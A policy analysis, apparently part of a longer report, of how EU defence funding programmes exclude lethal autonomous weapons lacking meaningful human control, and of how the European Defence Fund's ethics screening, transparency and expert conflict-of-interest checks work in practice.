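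The EU's statements on autonomous weapons have been weaker than its funding rule. In 2020 Josep Borrell, then its foreign policy chief, asked for "sufficient" human supervision but did not clearly call for a ban. Turek writes that some EU governments argued that special rules on weapons that target people were unnecessary or unworkable, although they had accepted such a rule for the Fund. These positions are easier to reconcile than Turek suggests, because a government that agrees not to spend EU money on a weapon can still build it, whereas a treaty could prohibit it from doing so.

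UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Instead, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to prepare a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

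A binding treaty, unlike a non-binding agreement, could affect EU funding without any change to EU law, because Article 10(6) already excludes whatever applicable international law prohibits. The text of either is unlikely to be ready before late 2028, when the Fund's last calls will be over, so it will matter more for the programmes that follow.

### Other EU programmes

The exclusion in Article 10(6) applies only to the Fund. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which supports joint purchases and larger production capacity, has a different exclusion. The European Parliament (2025) adopted EDIP's final text on 25 November 2025, and it took effect on 30 December, according to *EDIP takes force*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

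| Programme | Status | Autonomous weapons it may not support |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund | Runs until 2027 | Lethal ones that attack humans without the possibility of meaningful human control |
| EDIP | In force | Lethal ones that operate outside a responsible chain of human command, or that cannot be used lawfully in war |
| European Competitiveness Fund | Proposed for 2028–2034 | The same as EDIP, in the Council's version |

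The EDIP text published by the Council of the EU requires "a responsible chain of human command and control", but does not mention meaningful human control, which could be much harder to satisfy. Suppose a commander releases a munition that searches a valley for enemy soldiers and attacks them without further human input. The Fund could not pay to develop it if nobody could control which soldiers it attacked. EDIP might be able to pay for its production, because a commander ordered the attack and the weapon could be lawful in a place with no civilians.

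EDIP is stricter in other respects. Its exclusion covers weapons that attack vehicles and buildings as well as people, has no exception for defensive systems, and applies to all projects "related to" the forbidden weapons, which may include work on components. But these differences matter little if an ordinary military command structure is enough to make a weapon eligible. Parliament, which had insisted on meaningful human control for the Fund, accepted the weaker test for EDIP.

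The EU has also opened some of its civil research money to defence. The European Innovation Council, which supports start-ups through the Horizon Europe research programme, was previously limited to civilian work, as Science|Business' *MEPs’ vote reinforces push for a standalone FP10* reports. In December 2025 Parliament voted 519 to 119 to change Horizon Europe and several other programmes, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025). The Innovation Council can now support technologies with both civil and military uses, and invest in growing companies that work on defence.

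The Fund's exclusion does not cover this money. The practical difference may be small, because a start-up that makes navigation or image-recognition software would usually be eligible under the Fund's rules too.

The larger change would come in 2028, when the proposed European Competitiveness Fund would replace the European Defence Fund and repeal its regulation, including Article 10(6). Governments agreed their position on 16 June 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). Paragraph 19a excludes weapons that international law prohibits and repeats EDIP's wording on autonomous weapons. The Council seems to have added the paragraph, since the document keeps the Commission's original numbering.

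If this version becomes law, EU defence research grants will no longer require meaningful human control. The exclusion also appears only in the section on defence, while the Council's text allows any part of the fund to support technologies with both civil and military uses. A company developing recognition software under the digital heading might therefore not have to meet the defence conditions.

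Parliament can still ask for the older test. Its industry committee adopted a position on the new fund in November 2026 by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) reports. The full Parliament votes before talks with the Council begin, and the aim is to adopt the law in 2027, according to EERA (2026), an alliance of energy research organisations. The Council's position is only partial, and ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) notes that the detailed rules also depend on a deal over the EU's whole budget for 2028–2034.

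## How are projects checked for ethics, and does the check work?

Applicants first fill in an ethics questionnaire about their own project. If they or European Commission staff notice an ethical issue in a proposal that may get funding, independent experts examine it. The Commission and its experts screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and assessed six in more depth. The Commission has published very little about what they found, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is.

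### Why the Fund has its own review

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes under Article 2(3) (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Lawmakers reasoned that international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. If a company adapted its battlefield recognition software for the police, the Act would apply to the police version but not to the army's.

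Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions separately obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal. But this duty falls on states, and they do not have to publish their conclusions.

The Fund has a separate ethics review under Article 7 of the European Union (EU) regulation that established it. Projects must comply with EU, national and international law and with the ethical principles reflected in it. The Commission must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

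### From questionnaire to grant agreement

Suppose a consortium wants to develop a drone that finds enemy vehicles and recommends which ones to attack. Its members start with an ethics self-assessment, which includes a form asking whether the project involves sensitive matters such as human test subjects, personal data, environmental risks or AI. If so, they must explain how they will handle these matters, following a Commission guide for EU grants in general.

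Turek describes the guide's principles for military AI. The consortium would have to say which of the weapon's functions are automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, meaning unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Because the drone influences a human decision, the consortium would also have to explain "how humans will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of that decision. Another question is how applicants will make the AI's role clear to the people it affects. This question makes little sense for a drone that attacks a tank, though it would for software that assesses loan applications.

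Belgium asks about control more directly. On a form for applicants seeking national defence research money, the science policy office BELSPO asks whether their lethal autonomous weapon has "the possibility for meaningful human control", the same phrase as in the Fund's exclusion.

Project officers at the Commission then look for ethical issues that the applicants missed. If the drone proposal is on the funding list or the reserve list, the Commission screens it with independent experts. The experts need a security clearance. Article 7 also requires them to have varied backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics, and to come from as many EU countries as possible.

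The screening can end in clearance, conditional clearance or no clearance. With a conditional clearance, the consortium has to meet requirements, which may include appointing an ethics adviser. A proposal that gets no clearance remains in the competition while it goes through the ethics assessment, a deeper review for serious or complex issues.

If the Commission approves the drone, it writes any ethical conditions into the grant agreement. The consortium must also obtain any approvals it needs from bodies such as national ethics committees and data protection authorities before the relevant work starts. Small and mid-sized firms told the Commission that the screening and assessment had caused unexpected costs.

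### How many proposals has the review stopped?

The European Commission's interim evaluation gives these figures for the 2021–2023 calls, as of 31 July 2024:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals received | 514 |
| Projects awarded funding | 162 |
| Proposals that went through ethics screening | 142 |
| Proposals that went through an ethics assessment | 6 |

At least 20 funded projects therefore had no ethics screening. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 142 may have been on the reserve list and never received a grant. Projects can go unscreened because, according to a footnote in the evaluation, the Commission screens a proposal only if the applicants or its own project officers have found an ethical issue.

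This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other statements. In April 2024 it told Parliament that all proposals to the Fund "underwent an ethics review", which is accurate only if a quick look by a project officer counts as a review. That year it also promised "an ethics screening of all projects" in the 2024 call, which was more than it had done in earlier calls. PubAffairs Bruxelles republished the text containing that promise as *Record-breaking industrial interest under the 2024 round of the European Defence Fund*.

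Article 7 makes no exception for projects such as a new type of battery, which may raise no ethical question worth an expert's time. Skipping such projects is sensible in practice, but if the applicants and the project officer both overlook a problem, no ethics expert will see the proposal.

In June 2023 Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament for the Left group, asked whether the European Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and therefore required changes to it, suspended it or rejected it. The Commission replied almost ten months later that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional clearance, because the applicants had met the requirements while preparing their grant agreements. It did not say whether it had rejected any proposal that failed to get even a conditional clearance. This is also unclear from the evaluation's figures, which omit the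 results of the six assessments.

A lack of rejections would not prove that the review is weak. Companies know before they apply that certain autonomous weapons are excluded. A contractor for the Commission estimated, very roughly, that an average consortium spends €500,000 on a proposal, so few consortia would want to risk that money on a design the Commission might refuse. The Commission can also rule out unacceptable weapons when it writes the call, as it did for loitering munitions in 2025.

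The timing of the review makes rejection less likely. By the time the ethics experts screen a proposal, the Commission has already judged it good enough for the funding or reserve list. Adding a condition is then much easier than turning down a project that companies and governments want.

The conditions would be the best evidence of how strict the review is. They would show whether experts have changed weapons without rejecting projects, for example by making companies remove an autonomous function or redesign an operator's controls, or have mostly asked for more paperwork, which would achieve little. The Commission could publish the number and type of conditions without naming any project.

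### What the public can learn about two air combat projects

Two projects from the Fund's first call, EPIIC and EICACS, show how much the Commission is willing to disclose about AI in combat aircraft. EPIIC received €75 million to develop cockpit systems for fighter jets, including a virtual assistant for the pilot. EICACS received €74.8 million for common standards that would let crewed and uncrewed aircraft from different countries fight together.

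In December 2023 Demirel and Marc Botenga, another member of the Left group, asked which tasks EPIIC would automate and which the pilot would still control directly. They also asked how pilots would keep track of the legal and ethical side of their actions during complex combat. The Commission answered that pilots would "always supervise" all the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. It added that the grant agreement contained ethical conditions and recommendations, and that it was monitoring whether the project's AI complied with the EU's voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.

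The answer confirms that the review led to conditions for a major AI project, but the Commission did not list the automated tasks or state the conditions. "Supervise" is also vague when a pilot may have to fly a jet and watch several drones at once. Disclosing some details, such as exactly when the software takes over a task, could help an enemy. Disclosing whether a pilot has to approve each attack seems less dangerous.

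Botenga asked the Commission for at least five technical requirements for the AI on board aircraft in EICACS, and for the rules on certifying its critical parts. The Commission named none. It said that the project was developing guidance on how to test and approve AI functions, from safety-critical to non-critical ones, was using the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, and would consider civilian standards. The Commission had a better excuse here than for EPIIC, because the project was still working out the rules that Botenga wanted.

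### Is self-assessment enough?

In December 2024 the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, published a report on the Fund with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), which campaigns against EU arms funding. Its author, Pere Brunet, examined six projects that together received about a third of the first call's money, including EPIIC and EICACS. Brunet calls the ethics self-assessment "basically a box-ticking exercise" and argues that the Commission relies too heavily on what arms companies write about their own products. He also objects that this gives private applicants a responsibility that states have under international law.

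The first form consists largely of boxes to tick, but the guide also calls for written explanations, some of which would be difficult to give for a badly designed weapon. The experts can compare these explanations with the proposal's description of the technology, though the applicants wrote both. ENAAT asks how reviewers could reach a different view of a project if they know only what the applicant has told them. An experienced expert may notice a contradiction or a missing safeguard, but cannot discover a planned function that the consortium leaves out.

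Brunet wants civilian ethics committees and independent experts from outside the military to examine all AI systems in the Fund's projects. Brunet argues that complying with the EU's AI guidelines is not enough, because current AI is not fully reliable and its decisions are hard to explain, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for civilian deaths. This is a reasonable argument for stricter review of software that helps to select targets, but a weaker one for software that manages a ship's maintenance data.

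The report also finds the Commission's answers to Parliament "indefinite and insufficient". The criticism is fair for EPIIC, but the Commission answered some other questions plainly. It said that EuroHAPS, a project on surveillance airships and balloons, did not plan to use AI, and that FAMOUS2, a project on armoured vehicles, would not build uncrewed ones.

According to ENAAT's *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects*, the problems date from the precursor programmes and tend to be getting worse. The evidence for secrecy is strong, but the ENAAT report does not measure secrecy over time, so the claim that the problems are getting worse has less support.

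### How much has to stay secret?

In May 2024, ENAAT formally requested documents on how the Commission had reviewed the legal and ethical compliance of all 101 projects from the first two calls. The Commission treated this as a request for four general documents, one of which, the guide for applicants, was already public. DG DEFIS refused to release the other three, saying that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

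ENAAT appealed the next day, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in knowing that the EU was developing new weapons lawfully. The appeal is reproduced on ENAAT's web page *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The Commission's Secretariat-General decided the appeal on 1 August 2024 and, Brunet writes, ordered the release of all three documents: two versions of a guidance note on the laws of war and the method for evaluating proposals.

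The appeal was only a partial victory. Brunet found that the documents contained little more than lists of treaties and references, but ENAAT had asked for the reviews of actual projects. The appeal still shows that DG DEFIS had been too cautious, since the Commission's central office disagreed with it within six weeks.

The case for keeping the project reviews secret is stronger. An ethics expert who explains why a weapon might hit civilians may have to describe how its sensors fail, which an enemy could exploit. The proposals also contain trade secrets. In an earlier case, somebody asked for documents on whether EDIDP proposals complied with international law, and the Commission refused because disclosure could harm defence and companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, inspected a sample of the documents and found the refusal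 reasonable (*How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*).

That decision supports withholding the documents, but it does not require the Commission to withhold everything about the outcome. Article 7 requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible". In the interim evaluation, it met this duty by briefly describing the steps and giving the totals for screening and assessment.

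### Who checks the experts?

The Commission says it keeps the experts' names secret to protect them from pressure and to avoid exposing their specialist knowledge, which could put their security credentials at risk. Other EU programmes normally publish the names, so journalists or rival companies can point out an expert's connection to an applicant. For the Fund, the Commission has to find such conflicts itself.

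Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, investigated how well the Commission prevents conflicts of interest among the experts who score proposals and check costs, and among those who review ethics. In her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, dated 9 December 2024, she found that the Commission relied largely on information from the experts themselves. It did not systematically ask about shares, other financial interests or family connections. If an expert's spouse worked for an applicant and the expert said nothing, the Commission had no mechanism for finding out.

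O'Reilly's staff inspected nine internal notes on conflicts of interest that experts had declared. Only two contained a systematic assessment of the types of conflict in the Commission's code of conduct. In the other seven cases, the Commission had either failed to make a full assessment or failed to record it. It had still removed the expert from the affected proposals in all nine cases, and in one case from the whole call.

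The Commission had also acted more strictly than its rules required. According to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents*, it had classed all nine as "potential" conflicts, for which removal is optional. The Ombudsman's staff also saw three cases in which the Commission had discovered an undeclared conflict and excluded the expert. These were easy to find because the expert's employer was among the applicants.

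The Commission replied that it compared experts' CVs with the list of applicants, checked public sources such as LinkedIn and asked contacts in defence ministries when in doubt. Experts also had to sign a declaration that they were not involved in any proposal in the call. The Commission could audit an expert afterwards but had never done so. O'Reilly closed the case without finding maladministration, but suggested that experts complete a detailed declaration of their interests and that officials use a standard template to assess conflicts.

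O'Reilly expected the Commission to take up these suggestions in its interim evaluation, published in June 2025. The evaluation describes earlier conflict-of-interest checks and rules against using experts who work for an applicant or share the lead partner's nationality. These rules do not cover the financial and family interests that concerned O'Reilly. The 2024 and 2025 amendments to the law left Article 7 unchanged.

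According to the evaluation, the Commission has also lost valuable candidates for expert roles, such as self-employed former defence staff, because experts must already hold a valid security clearance when they apply. It also has too few experts from smaller countries. The clearance rule may be an even greater obstacle for the civilian ethicists whom Brunet wants to involve, since university philosophers seldom need a clearance for other work. The Commission can hardly drop the rule while experts read sensitive proposals, but governments could offer clearances to more ethicists.

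### After the grant is signed

The Commission promised Parliament in 2021 that it would monitor the ethical side of funded projects, according to an answer reproduced by IEU Monitoring. It repeated the promise in its answer on EPIIC.

The interim evaluation gives reason to doubt how well the Commission can do so. The Commission has accepted security arrangements for some projects that do not give it automatic access to their documents and results, which its project officers called a considerable challenge. The evaluation does not connect this problem with ethics, but it fairly clearly makes ethics commitments harder to check. If the consortium in the example agreed that a soldier would approve each of the drone's attacks, the Commission would need to see the design or watch a test to know whether the consortium had complied.

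National governments can fill part of this gap by appointing a project manager to follow the work. The Commission must consult this manager before making a payment. But the evaluation found that the manager's tasks were poorly defined and varied from project to project.
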